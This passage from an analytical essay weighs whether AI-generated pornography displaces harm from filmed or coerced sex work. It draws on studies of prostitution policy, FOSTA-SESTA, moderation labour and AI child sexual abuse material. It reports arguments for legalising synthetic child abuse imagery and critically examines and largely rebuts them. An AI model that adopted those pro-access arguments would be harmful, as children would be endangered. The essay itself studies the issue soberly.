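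Licensing also had a drawback. Nijmegen introduced strict licences in September 2007, after many women from Eastern Europe had started to work in its zone. The number of different women there each month fell from more than 80 to about 35, while the average number of clients fell by 30% to 35%. Bisschop and colleagues suspect that some of the women moved to the underground market, where supervisors and nurses could not reach them. An official who counted only the women in the zone would have concluded that street prostitution had fallen by more than half. An assessor who counts only videos on large adult sites could overestimate a fall in coerced filming in the same way.

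People argued over the zones as they had over Rhode Island's massage parlours. Police in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague said the zones led to trafficking and violence, and all three cities closed them between 2003 and 2006. Health workers replied that closing them would only spread street prostitution around the cities and make the women harder to help.

### Craigslist, Backpage and FOSTA-SESTA

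In 2002 the American classified-advertising site Craigslist began to add an "erotic services" section, city by city. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, used this staggered schedule to compare cities that had the section with cities that did not yet. They estimate that the section reduced murders of women by between 12% and 18% and reported rapes by between 7% and 9%. They attribute this to more sellers working indoors, screening clients before meeting them and finding suitable ones faster.

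Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019) object in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* that the study by Cunningham and colleagues does not measure murders of women in prostitution. Cunningham and colleagues had a reason for using total murders of women. They note in 2017 conference slides that murders of sex workers often go undetected for weeks, months or years, so monthly police reports miss many of them.

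The total creates a problem of scale, like the one that undid the medical cannabis result. Devon Brewer and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 2.7% of American women murdered between 1982 and 2000 were prostitutes. If so, preventing every such murder would have reduced the total by less than 3%, but the Craigslist estimates are four to seven times as large. Brewer and colleagues described their figure as conservative, and the share may be higher in large cities, but it would have to be several times higher for safer sex work to explain the whole estimate. Craigslist may well have made sex workers safer by some smaller amount.

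Backpage, the site that later dominated the market, shows how one platform could help some sellers and endanger others. In *Negotiated Safety?* (2024), Tjaden and David Makin found that female homicide rates were lower where public interest in Backpage was higher, across 120 areas between 2004 and 2018. This is a correlation, and the difficulty with using total homicides applies here too. But Zeng and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the public's child sex trafficking reports to America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children concerned Backpage advertisements.

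In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, two linked bills that removed legal protection from websites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking. Craigslist took down its personal ads two days later. In April federal authorities seized Backpage. Supporters hoped the law would cut trafficking, while opponents predicted that sex workers would lose the ability to screen clients and would suffer more violence.

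Zeng and colleagues tested both predictions by comparing cities that had used the two sites heavily with cities that had used them less. They found no effect on trafficking reports, prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes. Within a month, advertisers and visitors had moved to other sites, many of them abroad, in nearly the numbers the closed sites had lost. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once.

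Sex workers reported serious harm. *Erased*, a report by the sex-worker-led group Hacking//Hustling, surveyed people who sold sex online and on the street. According to the Daily Dot, 72.5% of online workers who relied on the trade for their income reported more economic instability after the law, and 33.8% of respondents reported more violence from clients. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to federal agencies cites a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers, in which almost 80% had lost an account on at least one platform and nearly 90% of those had lost income as a result.

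These accounts conflict less with the statistics than they seem to. Police records don't show unpaid rent or unreported assaults. Zeng and colleagues' method can't detect a harm that was equally bad in every city, such as a payment company closing sex workers' accounts nationwide. The surveys may overstate the harm, because people who had suffered were more likely to answer and there was no comparison group. The evidence suggests that the closures removed little trafficking and cost many consenting workers money, while their effect on violence remains uncertain.

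Across these cases, the harm from an hour of commercial sex depended on where and how people sold it. An assessor therefore can't assign that harm a fixed value, and should expect it to change if a new product pushes sellers from one place to another.

### Does paying for sex or watching pornography replace rape?

Cunningham and Shah's last explanation is that some men buy sex instead of committing rape. If pornography had the same effect, AI-generated video might reduce sexual violence by viewers as well as harm to performers. Evidence for either effect is weak.

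Sweden banned the purchase of sex in 1999. In March 2024 the economist Riccardo Ciacci reported that the ban had increased rape by as much as 62%. According to Retraction Watch's *Sex pay ban paper earns a retraction* (2026), three other economists doubted this because the number of reported rapes had been stable around the year of the reform. The journal appointed a committee, which found no misconduct but found a "fundamental error". The error was that some variables were so closely correlated that the model could not separate their effects. The journal retracted the paper in June 2025.

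The three critics published their own analysis as Adema, Folke and Rickne (2026), *No Evidence that Banning the Purchase of Sex Increases Rape*. When they ran the analysis that Ciacci's two papers described, the effect disappeared. Ciacci rejects the retraction and argues that a result can fail robustness checks without being wrong. That is true, but there is still no reason to believe the 62% figure. The corrected analysis also does not prove that the ban had no effect, because the ban applied nationwide and left no unaffected region for comparison.

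A separate study summarised by the Cato Institute (2023), an American libertarian think tank, compared European countries and found that liberal prostitution laws reduce rape while bans increase it. The researchers attribute this to substitution. But countries that change their prostitution laws may also change how they police and record rape, which could affect the figures in either direction.

For pornography, the two best-known studies reach opposite conclusions. In the working paper *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet*, the economist Todd Kendall compared US states between 1998 and 2003 and found that a rise of ten percentage points in internet access went with a fall of about 7% in reported rape. The effect was concentrated among offenders aged 15 to 19, who often lived with their parents and had the most to gain from private access to pornography. Kendall found no similar effect on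 other crimes.

In *Broadband Internet: An Information Superhighway to Sex Crime?* (2013), Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues studied Norway, where a public programme with a limited budget brought broadband to municipalities at different times between 2000 and 2008. Residents' own choices affected this timing less than they affected internet adoption in American states, which makes the Norwegian design stronger. They found that internet use substantially increased reports of rape and other sex crimes. Part of the increase could come from easier reporting or from offenders meeting victims online, but the researchers concluded that internet use also made some people more likely to offend, plausibly because those people watched more pornography.

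Neither study measured what people watched. Both used internet access as a stand-in, which also changed how people dated, socialised and spent their evenings. Even a perfect version of either study would describe a move from scarce to plentiful pornography, but AI-generated video arrives when anyone with a phone can already watch filmed pornography for free. If the Norwegian mechanism is right, the danger would come from any extra viewing that AI causes, and if Kendall is right, extra viewing could help, but an assessor has no good reason to add either effect to the calculation.

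### What performers have lost so far

Adult performers report falling incomes, but AI may not be the main cause. The research firm SWR Data surveyed more than 500 adult creators in autumn 2025 for *How Age-Verification Laws Are Cutting Into Creator Income*. It found that 45.2% had earned less than the year before, up from 38% in the 2024 survey, and 29% had earned more, down from 40%. Half of those earning $5,000 or less a month reported a drop, compared with 29.6% of those earning at least $10,000.

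The creators blamed age-verification laws, bank restrictions and social media censorship. SWR Data does not discuss AI, but the pattern would also fit competition from AI, since cheap generators would probably hurt less established sellers first. Live streamers were the least likely to report a loss. They depend less on the social media accounts that platforms close, and they are also harder for AI to imitate. A company that cited falling incomes as proof that its synthetic videos were displacing filming would be ignoring a legal change that happened at the same time.

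Some scholars expect little displacement. Easterbrook-Smith (2025), in *Pornographic aura, AI and the value of authenticity*, argues that viewers value knowing that a real person had a real experience, and that fans on subscription sites pay partly for a performer's limited time and attention. On this view, AI is a poor substitute for the performers who sell most directly to their fans, but it may be a better substitute for standardised studio scenes, where dozens of performers repeat the same positions on the same set.

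Some performers may be competing with AI trained on their own work. In MIT Technology Review's *The shock of seeing your body used in deepfake porn* (2026), the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid calls it a "reasonable assumption" that developers train AI on online pornography, because there is so much of it. It is nearly impossible to prove that a particular performer's work was used, since developers rarely disclose their data. Older contracts often gave publishers the right to use a scene with any technology invented later. Performers who signed them were thinking of a move from videotape to DVD, and could not have agreed to train a generator that would compete with them. According to nss magazine's *Sex workers are also adapting to AI*, which draws on reporting in The Economist, more performers now ask for contract clauses that forbid such training. Others license a digital copy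 of themselves, but this mainly suits those who are already famous.

Some training footage may also come from producers who deceived their performers. A generator trained on GirlsDoPorn videos, for example, would depend on the same kind of fraud that an assessor hopes it will prevent.

### Why willing performers may be displaced first

Coerced performers, unlike willing ones, cannot leave when the pay becomes too low. Bisschop and colleagues describe a model of prostitution by Samuel Lee and Petra Persson that makes a similar distinction. In that model, an outright ban reduces trafficking below its level under full legalisation only after it has eliminated voluntary prostitution. Lee and Persson modelled laws, not a new competing product, but voluntary sellers could leave first in both cases for the same reason. They find other work when terms worsen, while traffickers keep the people they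 control working as long as it is profitable.

In a hypothetical market, a studio that pays its performers spends $900 to make a scene and sells it for $1,000. A coercive producer, who pays the performer little or nothing, spends $500 on a scene that sells for the same price. If competition from AI pushes the price down to $800, the studio loses money on each new scene and stops making them, while the coercive producer still earns $300 per scene.

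The displacement credit can be much too large if an assessor assumes that the lost production had the same share of coercion as the whole market. Suppose producers film 1,000 hours a year, 100 of them under coercion, and AI reduces willing production by 30% and coerced production by 10%. Filming falls by 280 hours, of which only 10 hours, or 3.6%, were coerced. The assessor would apply the market's 10% share and credit the product with ending 28 hours of coerced filming. The coerced share of the remaining filming would also rise, from 10% to 12.5%.

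Viewers' preferences may push in the same direction. GirlsDoPorn sold its videos as the first experiences of ordinary young women. If Easterbrook-Smith is right that people pay for authenticity, fans of that genre are among the least likely to accept an AI-generated woman. Producers in that genre also have a strong incentive to deceive newcomers.

AI-generated pornography could instead displace coerced production before consensual production. Coercion lowers costs but brings legal danger, and a producer who risks 27 years in prison may give up sooner than a studio with a brand and loyal customers. Payment companies and large sites have also become stricter about proof of age and consent, which makes coerced material harder to sell. AI generators can produce extreme scenes that few willing performers would agree to. If some viewers of coerced material want only the acts, generators could draw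 them away first. No study has measured which effect is stronger. Researchers could start by comparing how much filming fell at studios that verify consent and at those that do not.

Performers who lose work to AI may also move to riskier work. Jennifer, a former performer whom MIT Technology Review interviewed under a pseudonym, now does in-person sex work, which she calls "not necessarily safer" and thinks AI is unlikely to replace. She stopped making pornography before AI could compete with her, so her case is not evidence of displacement. But if other performers make the same move because AI took their customers, they will face the risks that Craigslist and the Dutch zones may have reduced. Performers who stay may face pressure to perform acts they used to refuse. Octavia Red, who does not perform anal scenes, fears that viewers will choose fake videos of her doing so over subscribing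 to her site.

### The people who label abuse for AI

Some of the harm from a synthetic substitute falls on workers whom viewers and performers never meet. Developers who want a system to refuse abusive requests usually need people to read or view examples of abuse and sort them into categories. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to do this work. Sama's employees in Kenya read descriptions of child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while the contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

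One worker told Perrigo of recurring visions after reading a description of a man who had sex with a dog in front of a child. Employees said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70 and that counselling was available, though the workers found it inadequate. In a separate pilot project, Sama collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI and delivered a sample of 1,400, some of which showed child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never asked for illegal images and had not opened them. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI eight months early.

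This harm came from an attempt to make the product safer. An assessor who lowers a generator's estimated harm because it has good filters should therefore add the harm to the people who labelled the examples. Most of that harm occurs before anyone uses the system, so it belongs with the fixed harms that wide use can offset, although a developer may cause it again with each new model. It could shrink if AI systems take over more of the labelling.

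Sites for human-made content also need people to look at abuse. In December 2024, court filings in a Kenyan lawsuit against Meta and Sama's local company showed that a doctor had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. If viewers moved from uploaded to synthetic video, moderators might have less to screen. An assessor would have to compare the two workforces to decide whether synthetic video had reduced this harm or only moved it to different workers.

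## The hardest case: synthetic child sexual abuse material

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court made a displacement argument about sexual images of children who do not exist. In 1996 Congress had extended the federal ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, even if no child took part in making it. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, challenged the law, and the Court struck down that part of the ban.

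Child-protection bodies now use the term child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, because the word "pornography" can suggest consent. *AI CSAM* is CSAM that someone has created or altered with AI. As a substitute, it might displace some of the worst harm there is, but it can also do grave harm to children.

### The Court's argument about the market

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court had let states ban sexual images of real children for two reasons. The images are a permanent record of abuse, so circulating them injures the child again, and selling them gives abusers a financial motive to make more. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority in 2002, held that neither reason applied to an image that records no crime and was made without a victim.

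The government argued that virtual images belonged to the same market as real ones and so promoted the trade in both. Kennedy found this "somewhat implausible". If virtual images were identical to real ones, he wrote, the illegal images "would be driven from the market by the indistinguishable substitutes", since few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing children when computer images would do. In the terms used earlier, Kennedy expected a displacement rate close to one.

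Kennedy cited no evidence for this, and it depends on conditions that often fail. It assumes that producers abuse children to make images for sale, but an adult who abuses a child at home and records it has a motive that a cheap substitute does not remove. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to remove it, describes another source in its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026): images of older teenagers are often ones they took of themselves, which someone later leaked or obtained by threats. The argument also assumes that viewers do not care whether the child is real, and that the substitute is legal. A producer who would go to prison for either kind of image has less reason to switch.

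The Court's other answers were about free speech. The government had warned that offenders might show virtual images to children to persuade them to take part in abuse, and that the images might encourage viewers to commit crimes. Kennedy replied that the state may not ban speech merely because someone could misuse it or because it tends to encourage unlawful acts. The harms could still be real and large, so an assessor of harm cannot simply adopt these answers.

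The government's last argument was that prosecutors would struggle to prove that an image showed a real child. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, thought this was the government's strongest point but noted that it could not name one defendant who had been acquitted that way. He wrote that if technology ever made the existing laws impossible to enforce, Congress should be free to try a narrower ban. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) now describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse was generated by AI. It also says that IWF analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. Thomas's condition is therefore much closer to being met than it was in 2002, although the IWF gives no count of acquittals.

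The case also left out altered pictures of real children, which are a large part of today's problem. Nobody challenged the ban on them, so the Court did not rule on it, though Kennedy remarked that such pictures were closer to those in *Ferber*. His market argument covers only images of invented children.

### The argument about viewers

Kennedy thought that synthetic images would replace images made by abusing children. In *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* (2018), the philosophers Moen and Sterri claim that synthetic images could also replace abuse itself, because some people who might otherwise offend would use the images instead.

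Moen and Sterri begin by separating attraction from action. They argue that attraction to children is not immoral in itself because people do not choose it. Sexual contact with a child is wrong because it exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm, which is also why a child's agreement cannot make it acceptable. In their view, an image that involves no real child does not cause that harm. They then consider whether using such an image is wrong because it disrespects children, and reject this for people who use it to avoid harming anyone. The remaining question is a factual one, whether the images make their users more likely to abuse a child.

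Some of their evidence comes from users. In one internet survey, 84% of respondents said that erotic material involving children was a useful substitute for contact with them. These respondents had an obvious interest in giving that answer, and Moen and Sterri acknowledge that people may misremember or misunderstand their own behaviour. They rely more on a study by Jerome Endrass and colleagues, who for six years followed people charged with possessing CSAM. Among those with no earlier hands-on offence, viewing alone was not a risk factor for committing one.

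At best, that result suggests that viewing did not raise the risk, whereas a displacement credit requires viewing to lower it. The study also followed people the police had already caught, who may have behaved more carefully afterwards, and it could count only new offences that came to light.

Moen and Sterri conclude that access to synthetic material would probably reduce abuse. They would make it legal in some form and consider limiting it to people who register with a psychiatrist, though they note that many of the people it is meant for might refuse to register.

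### The Czech crime figures

Much of the case for displacement rests on comparisons of crime before and after a country relaxed its laws. The example people cite most directly is a 2011 study of the Czech Republic, where the communist government had banned all pornography. After the revolution of late 1989, pornography became widely available, and possessing even CSAM was not a crime during the 18 years the researchers examined. According to police figures, reported child sexual abuse fell sharply at first, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Reported rape did not increase over the whole period, even though robbery and other violent crime did. The researchers believed that pornography had served some potential offenders as a substitute.

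The first problem is that reported child abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, for reasons the researchers did not know. When reports fall steadily, the average after any date is lower than the average before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that reports fell by 20 a year from 1,500 in 1974 to 840 in 2007. The average after 1989 would be 25% lower than the average through 1989, even if nothing had happened in 1989.

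Around 1989, however, the country changed its government, police practices and economy as well as its rules on pornography, and the study had no comparison country that went through a similar revolution without changing those rules. The number of reports depends both on how much abuse takes place and on whether victims trust the police. The researchers partly recognised this when they attributed the late-1990s rise in reports to a government campaign against child prostitution and suggested that some accusations in divorce disputes were false. Changes in policing and reporting could also explain the fall.

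The study did not measure how many people viewed CSAM. Its indicators of availability were sales of pornographic magazines and, for later years, the share of households with internet access. It also had no information on the ages of offenders or victims. Even if CSAM did reduce abuse by its viewers, any photographs or films of real children also had victims, some of whom may have lived in other countries and so would not appear in Czech police figures. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether synthetic images would have the same effect, and it leaves out the harm to real children that synthetic images are supposed to displace.

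The researchers suggested a further test because the country later outlawed possession. If access had been preventing abuse, reports of abuse might rise after the ban. The comparison would still lack an unaffected group, but it would separate the effect of changing the law from that of the revolution.

Moen and Sterri cite similar patterns in Denmark, Japan, China and the United States, and accept that these correlations may not be causal. They also write that they know of no study with the opposite result, but they cite the Norwegian broadband study in a footnote. That study found a rise in reported sex crimes and had a stronger design than the Czech one.

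### Documented harms to real children

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) is the most direct reply to both displacement claims. Caoilte Ó Ciardha is a researcher at the University of Kent, John Buckley formerly led child safety at Google, and Rebecca Portnoff works for Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. Several of the harms they list fall on real children whatever the viewer does next, so their argument does not depend on showing that viewers go on to abuse children.

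Images of some of these children are in the training data, as in the open dataset that Bengio and colleagues describe. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that offenders also often use images of real victims to train their own models. The harm in the public dataset is documented, but a developer can avoid repeating it by filtering the data. That harm is therefore a strong objection to existing systems but a weaker one to the idea of a synthetic substitute.

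Other children appear in the images themselves. Offenders have made new images of victims whose abuse ended years ago, and of children whose relatives had posted ordinary photographs online. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), reports that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM in 2024 and 2025, a count that excludes victims who were not identified. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

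Children are also reporting this abuse. A British service lets under-18s ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 it has let them mark an image as possibly fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 397 such reports for all of 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026. Some children may be mistaken about how an offender made an image, and some of the increase may come from more children learning of the option, but each report comes from a child who believes someone has made a fake sexual image of them.

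Offenders have also used synthetic images for extortion. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion, in which 11% of the reports with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images of the child. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send an image, and the offender then made a fake one and threatened to use it unless the child sent real ones. In these cases synthetic material leads to new real material, so the displacement rate is below zero.

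When pupils use AI to make sexual images of other children, most of the abuse is probably market expansion, as with deepfakes of colleagues, because it adds victims without replacing other abuse. In a survey cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, one in ten minors knew of peers who had made such images. The practice is real, but the share of minors who do it is uncertain, because a whole class may know about the same incident.

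By hampering investigations, synthetic images harm children who do not appear in them. Police who find a realistic image have to work out whether there is a child to rescue, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that this takes time from cases of continuing abuse. Altering a photograph of real abuse can also remove details that would help police find the child. Companies do not label much of this material as AI-generated when they report it. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had marked just over 11,000. Nobody has measured how many rescues the extra work has delayed.

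This harm also undermines Kennedy's market argument. Synthetic images can drive out real ones only if viewers accept them as equivalent, and the most convincing images take investigators longest to check. Reliable labels could in principle reduce this conflict, but offenders who run a model on their own computers have no reason to add them.

### Escalation and new demand

It is much less certain whether AI CSAM leads its users towards abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two possible routes. A person who already seeks out increasingly extreme adult material may move on to synthetic images of children. Someone who is attracted to children but has held back for moral reasons or fear of the law may see synthetic images as a safe exception and gradually lose those restraints. Online communities that approve of the material could strengthen both effects.

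Ó Ciardha and colleagues' main evidence for escalation is a 2022 survey of anonymous CSAM users by Insoll and colleagues. Respondents who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. Many respondents also feared that their own behaviour would escalate. But people with a stronger sexual interest in children might both view more and seek more contact, even if viewing had no effect on them. The survey also predates the growth of AI CSAM. Ó Ciardha and colleagues call the evidence that harm-minimising beliefs raise the risk of offending "scant". Their conclusion that the case against AI CSAM rests on "well-established mechanisms" is fair for extortion or images of real children, but too strong for escalation.

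In 2025, 65% of the AI videos that the IWF identified fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the videos of real children. So a viewer who moved from real to synthetic videos would not necessarily see milder content. The difference may partly reflect where analysts searched, and the figures cannot show what viewers did afterwards.

The escalation claim and Moen and Sterri's substitution claim are opposite answers to the question of how viewing affects the viewer. Neither side has evidence that settles it, and the effect may differ from one person to another. An assessor who leaves the question open cannot count prevention as a benefit. Ó Ciardha and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI CSAM is harmless or less harmful, because they consider that claim "extraordinary". The consequences of error support their position, since children would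 be harmed if a policy of access turned out to encourage offending.

There is a commercial market for AI-generated CSAM. The IWF has found subscription services that let customers generate images of a chosen child, some clearly modelled on known victims. British prosecutors have convicted a man who made and sold AI CSAM, and Europol reported 25 arrests in an international operation in 2025. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that this market may fuel demand for images of real abuse, while Kennedy expected cheap substitutes to destroy that demand. Settling this would require knowing what customers bought before and what they buy now, and none of these sources includes that information.

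### Why the drug analogy fails

Supporters sometimes compare synthetic CSAM to supervised opioid treatment, which lowers deaths among people who use heroin. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that a clinic provides a measured dose and can watch the patient take it, whereas people use AI CSAM in private and can copy it without limit. Moen and Sterri's proposal that users register with a psychiatrist partly answers this objection, because it would bring users into contact with a professional, but it would not stop them from sharing the images.

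Methadone patients are already taking a dangerous drug, but a person who is attracted to children may never have abused a child and may never do so, as Moen and Sterri insist. If that person would never offend, the images displace no harm and can only leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Crediting the images with preventing abuse would require identifying people who would otherwise have offended and whom the images would stop. Neither Moen and Sterri nor Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe a way to do that.

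Ó Ciardha and colleagues allow that carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM, might help some people live without offending, provided that it neither depicted real children nor drew on images of them. They ask for strict standards of evidence and doubt that the need such material met would always be sexual. They also worry about what happens without that evidence, citing anecdotal reports that some technology companies give sexual images of fictional minors a lower priority because they seem less harmful than other CSAM.

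Their paper also makes a broader objection to displacement credits. They criticise judging harm "in relative rather than absolute terms" because it makes AI CSAM look minor beside the physical abuse of a child. This criticism is right about assessments that only compare harms, but it applies less to a net assessment that also publishes the gross harm.

### Has material from real abuse declined?

If synthetic images were replacing images of real abuse on a large scale, we might expect the amount of real material to fall as AI CSAM grew. The IWF and NCMEC publish the best-known figures.

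| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports to NCMEC | 36.2 million | 20.5 million | 21.3 million | — |
| NCMEC reports involving AI | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million | — |
| AI videos found by the IWF | — | 13 | 3,443 | — |
| AI images found by the IWF | — | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |

A fall in reports to NCMEC does not necessarily mean that harm has fallen. Between 2023 and 2024, reports of all kinds fell by 43%, while reports involving AI rose fourteenfold. According to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, NCMEC attributes the drop to changes in reporting and warns that it does not mean less harm. One such change lets companies bundle reports about the same viral content. The slight rise in 2025, to the 21.3 million reports in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), is equally hard to interpret. *Children at Risk* (2025), by the charity Our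 Rescue, says that NCMEC linked much of that year's growth in reports of enticement, trafficking and other exploitation to a law that widened companies' duty to report.

The AI total for 2025 also exaggerates the growth. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, and none of those contained actionable information. Of the rest, NCMEC could sort roughly 197,000 by how AI was involved. In about 145,000 (nearly three-quarters), users had put an existing abuse file into an AI system. Only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI CSAM.

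These reports are weaker evidence against replacement than they first appear. Most of the people in them already had abuse material and were using AI in addition to it. But companies can recognise a known abuse file when a user uploads it, and it is much harder for them to notice a new image made offline. People who use only synthetic material, the group the displacement argument is about, are therefore the least likely to appear in the reports.

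The IWF's figures show no decline either. In 2025 the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports as containing or linking to CSAM, 7% more than in 2024, and its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) calls 2025 the worst year on record for material its analysts found. AI-generated images made up 4,586 (1%) of the 449,298 images it recorded, and AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos.

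These shares are too small to reveal displacement even if it happened. If each of those AI images had replaced one image of a real child, the IWF would have found about 449,300 real images without AI instead of about 444,700, a difference of 1%. The number of confirmed reports changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons. So the rise in confirmed reports does not refute the displacement claim, since real material might have grown slightly faster without AI. But it does not support Kennedy's prediction that the market would abandon real images.

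The AI figures themselves have moved unevenly. The IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, up 14% on 2024. Only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, so roughly 7,000 must have been images. The number of images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. Images then rose again. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, Pandey (2026) reports 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF's annual report gives a slightly higher figure for 2025.

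These swings may reflect where analysts searched as well as what offenders made. The IWF proactively searches for material and warns against treating its data as a measure of global prevalence. Its totals are also not counts of abused children, because an image from years ago can keep circulating and one child can appear in thousands of images. A better test would track the number of newly made images of real children and newly identified victims, and compare places or periods that differ in access to synthetic material. Even then, police might identify more victims because their methods had improved.

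### The law in the United States, Britain and the European Union

American law still distinguishes between real and invented children, but less sharply than *Ashcroft* might suggest. In 2003 Congress replaced the "appears to be" ban with a narrower one on computer images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. Defendants can generally avoid conviction under this ban by proving that no actual child was used to make the image, but this defence does not cover images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate offence covers obscene images of child sexual abuse, even if the child does not exist. In 2008 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on offering or requesting material as child pornography, whether or not the material is real.

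The remaining gap is private possession. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, because the Supreme Court had held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead, and prosecutors appealed. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, also makes it a crime to publish sexual images of an identifiable child, including AI-generated ones, with the intent to abuse or humiliate the child or to arouse anyone. Most states have their own laws against AI CSAM.

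British law does not permit a synthetic substitute for photographs of child sexual abuse. It treats a realistic AI image in the same way as a photograph, and bans cartoons and other non-photographic images of abuse under a separate category. In its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, the government created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool for generating CSAM. It has also moved against guides for offenders and software that makes nude images from ordinary photographs. Kennedy's prediction assumed that producers would switch to synthetic images to escape prosecution, but switching would not protect them in Britain.

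European Union law falls between the two. A 2011 directive already covers realistic images of children who do not exist, but it lets member states exempt material that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, as long as no real child's abuse went into it and there is no risk of it spreading. The IWF says that definitions vary and that AI CSAM is not illegal in every member state. A proposed replacement would criminalise making and distributing AI CSAM, along with written instructions for abusing children. Legislators were still negotiating it in March 2026, and in October the IWF (2026) again urged the EU to act.

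## May harm spared to some offset harm done to others?

The argument for subtracting displaced harm starts from the idea that an injury matters equally whoever suffers it. Suppose users of an AI video product make deepfakes of 20 women, but the product also stops producers from coercing 30 female performers. An assessment that counts only the deepfakes leaves out the performers. A regulator who relied on it to ban the product would prevent 20 injuries but unknowingly allow 30 others, which may well be worse.

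The performers who are spared harm are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself can go to the police or a journalist, but a woman who is better off because no producer recruited her never learns that she was spared.

Most people accept this reasoning about vaccines. If a vaccine seriously injures one person and saves a thousand for every million recipients, regulators approve it, and a report that listed only the injuries would seem absurd. But people who take a vaccine, like methadone patients, get both the protection and the risk. The women an AI product protects are mostly not the women it puts at risk, and the main objections to netting depend on that difference.

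### Adding harms across separate lives

People often accept a harm now to avoid a worse one later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an introduction to the debate, gives the example of going to the dentist. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's total well-being, extend this reasoning across lives, so that harming one person can be worthwhile if it prevents greater harm to another. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Unlike the dental patient, a woman depicted in a deepfake doesn't benefit from the harm she suffers, even if it spares a performer from harm.

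Robert Nozick drew a stricter conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that there is no larger being that loses a little through one woman's injury and gains more through another's escape, so sacrificing the first woman simply uses her for someone else's benefit. He treated rights as limits on what each of us may do, rather than as a goal of minimising the total number of violations, whoever commits them. Nobody may therefore violate one woman's right, even to prevent two violations elsewhere.

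Supporters of netting can reply that the spared performer has a separate life too, and that leaving her out of the assessment does not respect it. They can also point out that most people already add up harms across people in some choices. For example, most would send a lifeboat to five drowning people rather than one if it could not reach both groups, although no single person experiences five deaths. This answers the objection only in part, because the lifeboat crew did not put anyone in danger, while the content being assessed does harm people.

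Giving extra weight to people who are worse off does not remove the problem either. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* concludes that prioritarianism, which does this, fails to respect the distinction between people in much the same ways as utilitarianism. An assessor who doubled the weight of harm to coerced performers because their lives were going worse would still be weighing one woman's gain against another's loss.

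### Doing harm and preventing it

Many people think hurting someone is worse than failing to prevent an equal hurt. An assessor could reflect this by giving more weight to harm a product causes than to harm it prevents. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster discusses Jeff, who eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. Foerster suggests that someone who thinks such offsets can work might still require the reason for the good deed to be two or three times as strong as the reason against the bad one.

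If harm done counts three times as much as harm spared, the break-even displacement rate becomes 3 × a/b. In the earlier worked example, where a synthetic hour did 2 points of harm (a) and an old hour did 10 (b), the rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A product with a displacement rate of 0.3 would reduce total harm but fail the weighted test.

The weight a harm should get depends on who does it. A user who makes a deepfake harms the woman in it, and a producer who coerces a performer harms the performer. A company that sells a generator makes deepfakes easier to make and coercion less profitable, so it bears more responsibility for the deepfake than a bystander but less than the user. If the company collected footage of abuse to train the system, it can't share the blame for that with its users.

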